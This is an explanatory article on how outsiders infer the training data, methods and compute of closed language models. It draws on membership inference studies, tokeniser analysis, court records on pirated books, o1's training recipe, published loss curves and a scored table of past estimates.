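WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so a classifier could do well just by looking for recent dates. For another dataset, made up of scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This caught 10.6% of the members with no false alarms. Even a one-month gap was detectable, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain either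 "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference that month.

These experiments couldn't show whether the models had forgotten their training data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) repeated the test on a split of the Pile whose two sides blind classifiers could not tell apart. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of the models, which had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

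It is also hard to define a non-member, because a model can be trained on much of a text's wording without being trained on the text itself. Duan and colleagues found that on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia pages and scientific papers also appeared in the training data.

### What the stronger tests needed

The attacks in those experiments used little compute, so a stronger attack might have worked. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They attacked each target model using 128 reference models of the same design, each trained on a random sample from the same pool of text. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target was trained on each text only once, as is common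 in large training runs. When they trained one small model on half as much data and passed over it twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The published version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many of the verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they were statistically no different from coin flips.

No outsider could do this to GPT-5 or Claude, because it would require the model's design, a sample of its training data and the money to train over a hundred copies.

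In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the test an even better reference. They repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published the training data and its exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the data. The reference was the official model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions.

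For documents the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the basic test caught only 3.8% of them, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Without any reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance. Documents were much easier to detect when the model had seen them repeatedly, and the test caught most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. This may be why famous books, which people copy and quote across the web, are much easier to detect than obscure ones.

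In the same experiment, the model also became better at predicting scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted into its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. This general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on the paper itself. A publisher who found that a new model predicted its articles better than an old one did would therefore have little evidence that the new model had trained on them.

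Collections are much easier to test than single documents because small differences add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs if the reference was a separately trained copy of the model, and 87 if it was only an earlier checkpoint. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had also argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that these tests work on language models only when the investigator combines many documents. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore much better placed than a novelist, if it can find similar articles that it knows the developer did not use.

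That condition is hard to meet, and without it nobody knows the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes that such tests are unsound as proof, with exceptions for extraction, watermarked text and random canaries. A canary is a string that an author picks at random and hides in a document before publishing it. If the author picks from a million possible strings, a model that was not trained on the document has a one-in-a-million chance of predicting the chosen string better than all the others. The method therefore has a known error rate, but it only works for authors who inserted a canary before publishing. It also needs a way to score the strings, and most closed models no longer return log probabilities.

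### The O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical manuals. Co-author Tim O'Reilly runs the company, as the paper discloses. The researchers gave the models a multiple-choice quiz. Each question showed four versions of a paragraph, one from the book and three paraphrases by another model, and asked which was the original. They asked each question 24 times, once for each possible order of the options.

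They then compared books published before GPT-4o's October 2023 training cutoff with books published after it. On paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.56, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The study therefore separates members from non-members by date, the design that Das and colleagues showed to be unreliable. They did not test the book dataset that came with this quiz method, but expected it to have the same flaw as the others. Rosenblat and colleagues reply that the quiz compares a paragraph only with paraphrases of itself, which mention the same names, dates and ideas. This removes the most obvious clues, but paraphrases of older books might still be easier to spot for some reason unrelated to training. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training cutoff, when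 guessing would give 25%.

Several of their checks support the result. Paraphrases from two other models gave AUCs at least as high. They also repeated the test with false, earlier cutoff dates, which should have worked just as well if writing style were the cause. The false dates gave paragraph-level AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, against 0.635 for the real one. But the 95% interval for the real date runs from 0.504 to 0.750, which barely excludes chance and includes the results for the false dates. GPT-4o mini's failure supports the result less than it seems to, because a smaller model may miss stylistic clues as well as memorise less.

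The bigger weakness is that the test used only 24 books, and only five of them came out after the cutoff. An AUC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in 78 of the 95 possible pairings, but each newer book appears in 19 of the 95. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 0.96. O'Reilly had also released draft chapters of two of the newer books before the cutoff, so GPT-4o may have trained on parts of them. This probably made the AUC too low. Dropping one of the two raised the AUC for all text, paywalled and free, from 0.79 to 0.86, but that leaves four newer books, only three of which GPT-4o certainly could not have seen.

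The study makes it fairly likely that GPT-4o had seen some of the older books, though it doesn't prove this for any one of them. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI got them. GPT-4o recognised the free previews (AUC 0.64) less well than the paywalled text, but the difference disappeared when Rosenblat and colleagues compared passages from either side of each preview's cutoff. All the books they tested were in LibGen, but readers also quote such manuals online.

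### Traces in tokenisers and knowledge cutoffs

A model's tokeniser gives evidence about the overall make-up of its training data. Most developers build their tokenisers with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into one token, then recounts and repeats. The finished tokeniser includes an ordered list of these merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) showed that an outsider can use this list to infer the mixture of languages and code in the sample.

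Suppose, to simplify, that the sample contains only English and computer code. Per thousand characters, "th" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a double space occurs once in English and 40 times in code. If the algorithm merged "th" first, it must have been more common overall. Writing w for the share of English:

**30w + 5(1 − w) > 1w + 40(1 − w), so w > 0.55**

Now suppose that the double space came next, ahead of "in", which occurs 25 times in English and 4 times in code:

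**1w + 40(1 − w) > 25w + 4(1 − w), so w < 0.60**

Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 55% and 60%. A real merge list has tens of thousands of entries, each of which adds more constraints. The investigator needs the merge list and sample texts that resemble the developer's. As *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains, the vocabulary alone doesn't record the order of the merges, so it is much harder to use.

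This method gives information about the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the model's training text. Developers often design a tokeniser with future models in mind, and they can reuse an old one after changing their training data. The method is therefore better evidence of which languages a developer cared about than of what a particular model was trained on.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, gives another clue. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models on successive versions of the same documents, such as monthly snapshots of a Wikipedia page, to see which version each model knew best. The effective cutoff often differed drastically from the one the developer stated, and it varied from source to source. One cause is that a recent web crawl still contains many old copies of pages, so a model with a stated cutoff of December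 may know Wikipedia mainly as it was a year or more earlier.

An investigator can also ask a model about dated events and see when the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok 4 answered well on events up to late 2024, then became much less accurate and began refusing to answer. It interpreted the two changes happening together as a sign that the training data ended there. That is plausible, but post-training can produce a similar pattern by teaching a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff.

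Cutoffs mainly help rule things out. A model that reliably describes events from March must have been trained on something written in March or later, unless it can search the web. If it can't describe any, the developer may still have trained it on a few documents from that month, as the O'Reilly draft chapters show for books with a later official date.

### Journalists' searches and court records

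Much of what the public knows about training data comes from people who looked at the data itself. In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a tool that let authors search Books3 for their own work, and in 2025 it did the same for LibGen. A match shows that a pirated copy was available to any developer who wanted it. A reader also needs evidence that a developer used the collection before concluding that its model trained on the book. Meta provided that evidence for its first Llama model by naming Books3 in its own paper. For later Llama models, LibGen became a reasonable suspicion only after court papers showed that Meta had used it.

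Those papers came from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by a group of authors. Ars Technica reported in February 2025 that, according to the plaintiffs, Meta had downloaded more than 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries. In emails that the court unsealed, an employee wrote that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The size of the download is weak evidence of how much Meta trained on. At about four bytes per token, 81.7 terabytes of plain text would be about 20 trillion tokens, more than the 15.6 trillion used in all of Llama 3.1's training. Pirated books often come as scans or in several editions, and developers remove duplicates and poor-quality text before training.

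In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The company kept both in a central library and trained different models on different selections from it. It also kept some pirated copies after deciding not to train on them. A book's presence in that library therefore doesn't establish that any version of Claude was trained on it.

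The suspicion that leading developers had taken books from pirate libraries proved right for both Meta and Anthropic, and books from those libraries reached both companies' training data. Internal records that the companies had to hand over confirmed this. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, neither group of authors suing the companies had shown the court that the models could reproduce much of their books. Extraction has mattered more in Germany, where a court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. The court found that both the text a model reproduces and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. OpenAI has appealed.

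Reports about YouTube rest on weaker evidence. In April 2024 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had used its speech-recognition software Whisper to transcribe a huge number of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. The newspaper's unnamed sources could well have known about the work, and Whisper was clearly capable of it, so the claim is probably true. Confirming it would require a statement from OpenAI or records like those the authors obtained from Meta and Anthropic.

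The difference between downloading and training also determined what Anthropic paid for. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, but refused to dismiss the claims over the pirated copies. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

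## Inferring the training method behind a released model

Outsiders can know what text went into a model without knowing what the developer did with it. Developers usually describe their methods in a sentence or two, and outsiders try to infer the rest.

Outsiders often start with staff remarks and hiring. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that win by searching ahead, joined OpenAI and wrote that he would try to make methods from games truly general. Job advertisements also offer clues. A company that advertises for engineers to run reinforcement learning across thousands of chips presumably plans to do it. But these clues are about plans, and a developer can try a method for a year without using it in a product.

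Outsiders also look for clues in the product. In 2025, before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tried to work out which models OpenAI had built from which others. It relied mostly on knowledge cutoffs and API prices. If a reasoning model's training data ends on a different date from a base model's, the two are unlikely to be related, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. Release dates helped too, since a developer needs time and chips for each stage of training.

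Researchers can also try to reproduce a model's behaviour. If they succeed, they have shown that their method can produce it, but the developer may have used a different one.

### How OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The model worked through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this text, so outsiders couldn't study the full reasoning.

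Many researchers guessed that o1 relied on tree search, in which a program tries several next steps, scores them and explores further from the best ones, as chess programs do. Another common guess was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The two fit together well, since tree search has to score unfinished solutions.

These guesses had some basis. In November 2023 the press had reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, and the name reminded people of a search algorithm called A*. Earlier that year OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems. A reward model trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. Brown's arrival also suggested search. All this was good evidence of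 what interested OpenAI in 2023 but only indirect evidence about o1.

OpenAI said in its launch post that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Brown added that o1 was a model trained to write very long chains of thought, and that he wouldn't call it a "system". His description is evidence against a separate search program guiding the model as it answers. It doesn't settle how OpenAI trained the model, because OpenAI didn't say whether the reward for reinforcement learning came from final answers or from graded steps.

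In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with a paper that described a much simpler recipe. For a trial version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program checked whether each final answer was correct, or ran the code against tests. There was also a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

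**advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

Suppose 4 out of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method needs no search tree, and nobody has to grade individual steps.

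R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. The finished R1, which DeepSeek also trained on written examples of reasoning, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek had also tried the alternatives, process reward models and tree search. With process reward models, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether a step was correct, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and because it was hard to train a model to score unfinished answers. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures didn't prove these methods couldn't work.

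The caution was justified, because that same month Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, which combined tree search with a model that scored individual steps. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 90.0% on MATH, a standard benchmark, compared with 85.5% for o1-preview. Two teams had reached o1's level in mathematics within weeks of each other, one with search and step scoring and one without. The two methods can't both be OpenAI's, so matching o1's performance doesn't show how OpenAI trained it.

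R1 showed that a model can reach o1's level without tree search or step-by-step grading, so o1's abilities are no longer evidence that OpenAI used them. The best evidence about o1 itself came from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found "some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen was in a position to know, and his remark fits the launch post. By the grades used above for leaks, OpenAI has confirmed that it used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and its recipe was probably broadly like DeepSeek's. Chen said only "some" of the ideas, so OpenAI may also have graded individual steps or used search to produce training examples.

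### Whether OpenAI built its reasoning models on GPT-4o

AI Futures Project guessed that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. It thought that the name o3 referred to two different models. OpenAI announced an o3 in December 2024, but the o3 it released in April 2025 had substantially different scores, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark confirmed that it was not the model they had tested. AI Futures Project suggested that the December model came from GPT-4o and the April model from the newer GPT-4.1. It considered GPT-4.5 as the base for the December model but thought this less likely, partly because the training would have taken so much compute in a short time.

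The knowledge cutoffs fit this account. OpenAI listed October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1, and June 2024 for both GPT-4.1 and the released o3. These matches don't prove it, because GPT-4.5 also had an October 2023 cutoff.

Prices were a mixed guide. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o, so anyone judging by price alone would have concluded that o1 was a much larger model. In hindsight, price looks like a better clue for o3, because in June 2025 OpenAI cut o3's price to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-4.1's.

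The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 offer a more direct test. OpenAI calculated them with the formula above for membership inference, so a loss of 0.904 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 to about 42%.

Since reinforcement learning doesn't affect these figures, two products with the same base model should have identical loss. The table's values come from the two companies' charts, as listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

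| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each of the two companies measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

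The match between GPT-4o and o1 is evidence that OpenAI reused the base. Its strength depends on how likely a new base would have been to match by chance. Suppose a new base's loss was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.87 and 0.91. It would then be within 0.001 of GPT-4o's loss one time in twenty, whereas a reused base's loss would always be. Someone who initially gave reuse a 50% chance should now give it about 95%.

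That range may be too wide. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have different tokenisers, so they almost certainly don't share a base, yet they seem to have similar losses. If new OpenAI bases from this period usually landed between 0.895 and 0.905, one in five would match GPT-4o by chance, and the same calculation would give 83%. Together with the matching cutoffs, this still makes it probable that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

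The case is weaker for o3, whose loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's. An identical base should not show even this small difference. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o a little further on newer text, or it could have started from GPT-4.1, as AI Futures Project guessed. The June 2024 cutoff rules out an unmodified GPT-4o but fits either explanation. OpenAI's figure presumably describes the released o3, in which case it is not evidence about the December version.

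A difference in loss doesn't rule out a common origin either. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan described several ways a developer can shift a model's loss without making the final product weaker. One is to change how the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, falls towards the end of pretraining. Another is to format the test text slightly differently from the training text. Either change between two releases could give models with a common ancestor different losses.

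AI Futures Project did worse on GPT-5. It expected OpenAI to build the model on GPT-4.5 or on a new base of similar size, and estimated the training compute at about 1e27 FLOP. GPT-5 came out in the middle of the flat stretch that Mowshowitz describes, when the losses of OpenAI's models were close to GPT-4's and worse than GPT-4.5's. A base as large as GPT-4.5 would probably have had a lower loss, so OpenAI most likely used a smaller one, as Epoch AI's compute estimate also suggests.

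It is harder to say whether this smaller base was GPT-4o. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. The flat losses fit that claim. But GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff is September 2024, almost a year after GPT-4o's, so OpenAI must at least have trained on newer text. AI Futures Project argues that a base updated in this way is effectively a new one, so whether OpenAI reused GPT-4o depends partly on what counts as a new base.

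The same problem comes up with Anthropic's three Sonnets. Their equal losses suggest a shared base, and three equal values are more persuasive than two. But Anthropic gives a cutoff of April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one about six months later for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two models can't have had exactly the same pretraining data.

The match is also less precise than it looks, because Anthropic's losses vary over a smaller range. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.042 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, while OpenAI's fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra over a similar period. If the two companies made similar progress, a difference of 0.001 on Anthropic's scale is equivalent to about 0.003 on OpenAI's. At that level of precision, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all count as tied. The losses are compatible with Anthropic having either continued training one base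 or pretrained a new model of similar quality.

### Whether pretraining had stalled

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. The Information wrote that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". By January the claim that pretraining gains were slowing had appeared in policy research. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better AI, just as growing evidence suggested this approach "may be hitting a wall".

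For the models that OpenAI sold, the published losses largely support the reports. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Most of the company's progress in 2024 and 2025 must have come from something other than lower loss, mainly reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed.

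Larger runs had not necessarily stopped working. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. At the average rate, that improvement would have taken about fifteen months, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only nine months after GPT-4o. The model was still a disappointment as a product, because it was expensive to run and scored below o1, which had a weaker base but much more training in reasoning. The people who told reporters that the model had let them down may well have described it accurately, but their evidence didn't establish that pretraining had reached a limit.

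Raschka (2026) also goes a little too far in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* by taking OpenAI's curve as proof that pretraining never plateaued. The curve plots loss against release date, so a flat stretch could mean that extra compute no longer helped or that OpenAI was using its compute for other things. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be needed to settle the dispute over diminishing returns.

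Cotra and Denain date the end of the flat period to February 2026. OpenAI's loss then fell by about 0.156 a year, and they base their sevenfold speed-up on that rate. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

Part of that sevenfold jump is probably OpenAI catching up. In 2025 it sold models with older or smaller bases, which kept its curve flat even though it had already done better with GPT-4.5. The loss didn't return to about GPT-4.5's level until GPT-5.5, more than a year later. A straight line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out the models in between and gives a fall of about 0.066 a year, which is still three times the earlier rate.

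Anthropic's curve bends less sharply. Its loss fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.016 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is a little under three times as fast. This suggests that the sevenfold figure depends partly on which models OpenAI chose to release. However, the calculation uses only three points and includes an unreleased model, whereas Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit.

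The measurements may also exaggerate or hide some of the change. OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokeniser and 900 with the new one. If two models, one using each tokeniser, predict the passage equally well and both have a total loss of 900, the loss per token is 0.90 with the old tokeniser and 1.00 with the new one. Without a correction, the switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, which use the same tokeniser.

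The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and developers have been training newer models on more code, so loss on this test could fall faster than loss on ordinary text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. For 19 open-weight reasoning models with known base models, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' cutoffs. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. These were not OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, so the objection could still explain some of the fall.

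Ivanov's main result is that among models with the same base loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (13.3 points a year). Roughly half of the progress therefore did not require a better base model, which helps explain why reports of a stall could be partly right while AI kept improving.

Capability gains and reductions in loss also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models were on the rise and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not accelerate by a similar factor, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. Anyone who inferred the state of pretraining from test scores would have been wrong in both periods.

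Neither company has said exactly what caused the faster fall. Larger training runs are probably not the main explanation at Anthropic, which says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Better data and more efficient algorithms are likelier causes there.

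## Scoring past estimates against later disclosures

Anthropic's remark about 1e26 FLOP gave outsiders a rare chance to check their compute estimates. Developers have disclosed enough other facts to score a small number of other estimates, but they have never confirmed or denied many of the best-known claims about their models.

### The rules

An estimate counts only if someone made it before the disclosure. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $63 million for training GPT-4 doesn't count, because Altman had said three months earlier that the cost was more than $100 million. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't count either, because Epoch AI calculated it from the cost Anthropic had given.

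The estimate and the disclosure must also describe the same quantity. Altman's figure may have included experiments and staff, so it would be a poor test of SemiAnalysis's estimate even if he had given it later.

The disclosed value has to come from the developer or its records. A second leak doesn't count, even if it closely matches the first. Jensen Huang's remark about a model with 1.8 trillion parameters doesn't count either, because Nvidia only supplied the chips.

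Agreement between two outsiders can't substitute for a disclosure, because two people who start from the same leaked size for GPT-4 can easily reach the same wrong answer. Thompson (2026), whose Models Table lists sizes for hundreds of models, cites Erdil's matching figure of about 200 billion parameters as an external check. Thompson applies the figure to o1, though Erdil was estimating GPT-4o.

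Numerical estimates are scored by how many times too high or too low they were and, if they came with a range, by whether it contained the disclosed value. Yes-or-no claims are scored as true or false. A claim counts as wrong if it is false or off by more than a factor of three, the widest error that Epoch AI allows for its top confidence grade.

### Eighteen claims

| Claim | Date | Kind of evidence | Disclosed value | Result |
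|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will have 100 trillion parameters | Aug 2021 | Testimony | Altman denied it, Jan 2023 | False |
| PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters | May 2023 | Testimony | None | Not scorable |
| GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters | July 2023 | Testimony | None | Not scorable |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo has 20 billion parameters | Oct 2023 | Testimony | None | Not scorable |
| Turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million | Jan 2025 | Compute | $294,000, Sept 2025 | Factor of 3.4 |
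| Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1e26 FLOP or more | Feb 2025 | Compute | Anthropic said it took less, Mar 2025 | False |
| GPT-5 took about 5e25 FLOP | 2025 | Compute | None | Not scorable |
| Claude Opus 4.x took 3e26 FLOP | 2026 | Compute | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 1e26, Dec 2026 | Factor of 3 or more, if Opus 4.x is among them |
| OpenAI's ada and babbage have 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters | May 2021 | Clues to size | Hidden sizes that fit, 2024 | True |
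| GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters | Dec 2024 | Clues to size | None | Not scorable |
| Grok-3 has 3 trillion parameters | 2025 | Clues to size | 3 trillion, Nov 2025 | Factor of 1 |
| Hidden sizes of five OpenAI models | Early 2024 | API measurement | OpenAI confirmed all five | Factor of 1 |
| miqu is a Mistral model | Jan 2024 | Signs of origin | Mistral confirmed it | True |
| OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o | 2025 | Signs of origin | Equal losses, but no statement | Not scorable |
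| Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi | Mar 2026 | Signs of origin | Cursor confirmed it | True |
| Meta and Anthropic took books from pirate libraries | 2023–24 | Training data | Court records, 2025 | True |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books | 2025 | Training data | None | Not scorable |
| o1 relies on tree search | 2024 | Training method | None | Not scorable |

In May 2023, CNBC cited internal Google documents saying that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had already said that its largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the original PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, but used more training compute. The leaked numbers are consistent with both statements. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, they imply about 7.3e24 FLOP, compared with 2.5e24 for PaLM, which Google trained on 780 billion tokens. CNBC's report is probably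 right, but Google never confirmed the size.

The claim about ada and babbage was an early success for estimating model size from test scores. In 2021 OpenAI sold several versions of GPT-3 without disclosing their sizes. Leo Gao, of the research group EleutherAI, compared their scores with those OpenAI had published for eight sizes of GPT-3, and matched ada to the 350-million-parameter version and babbage to the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Three years later OpenAI confirmed that ada and babbage had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. Among the eight published versions, only the two Gao chose have those dimensions. His task was easier than that of today's investigators because he could choose from a list of published sizes.

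When DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, it did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million. In September, DeepSeek reported that the whole process had cost $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That total also includes the trial version, R1-Zero, and generating some training examples, so Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning alone was too high by a factor of 3.4 or slightly more.

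Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, grouped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a new generation of models trained on about 10^26 FLOP or more. Anthropic then contacted him to say that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", and he added a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Anthropic gave no figure, so the size of the error is unknown.

| Kind of evidence | Claims | Scored | Right |
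|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Compute | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Clues to size | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| API measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs of origin | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Training data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training method | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 6 |

So three of the nine scored claims were wrong, or four of ten if Anthropic's statement covers Opus 4.x. These are a convenience sample of claims that became well known or that a disclosure happened to settle. Even if the nine had been drawn at random, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

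The results for each kind of evidence are more informative than the total. Outsiders did well when they had something specific to examine, such as a model's weights, a name left behind in software or the numbers an API returned, but both scored claims about compute were wrong. All three wrong claims were too high, and if the claim about Opus 4.x is wrong, it is too high as well.

Of the scored claims about quantities, only the one about Grok-3 came with a range that could be checked. So nobody can yet tell from real cases whether estimators' 90% intervals for closed models contain the true value 90% of the time.

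### Anthropic's statement about 1e26 FLOP

The largest recent test of compute estimates came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, often far less, including some that had advanced the frontier.

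The statement is useful because it covers a leading developer's current products and because Anthropic had reasons not to make it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to publishing the figure. But he was also arguing that laws that single out models above 1e26 FLOP miss some capable ones, and low numbers support that argument.

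On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, wrote that McCandlish had since clarified that the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining. Outsiders therefore cannot defend a high estimate by supposing that reinforcement learning made up the difference.

Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, replied in the same thread a few hours later. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic used 3e26 FLOP for the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 series. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and the usual rule gives the same total:

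**6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP**

It also assumed a cluster equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, computing in 8-bit format. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would deliver 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days.

After McCandlish's statement, Nesov changed several assumptions at once. The new guess has 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens for each, and about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic:

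**6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP**

Halving the number of chips halves the compute, and so does switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The hardware-based estimate is therefore nearly the same again, about 7.7e25 FLOP. Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips run customers' requests less efficiently, because a smaller model would otherwise be so cheap to serve that Anthropic's estimated profit margins would be too high.

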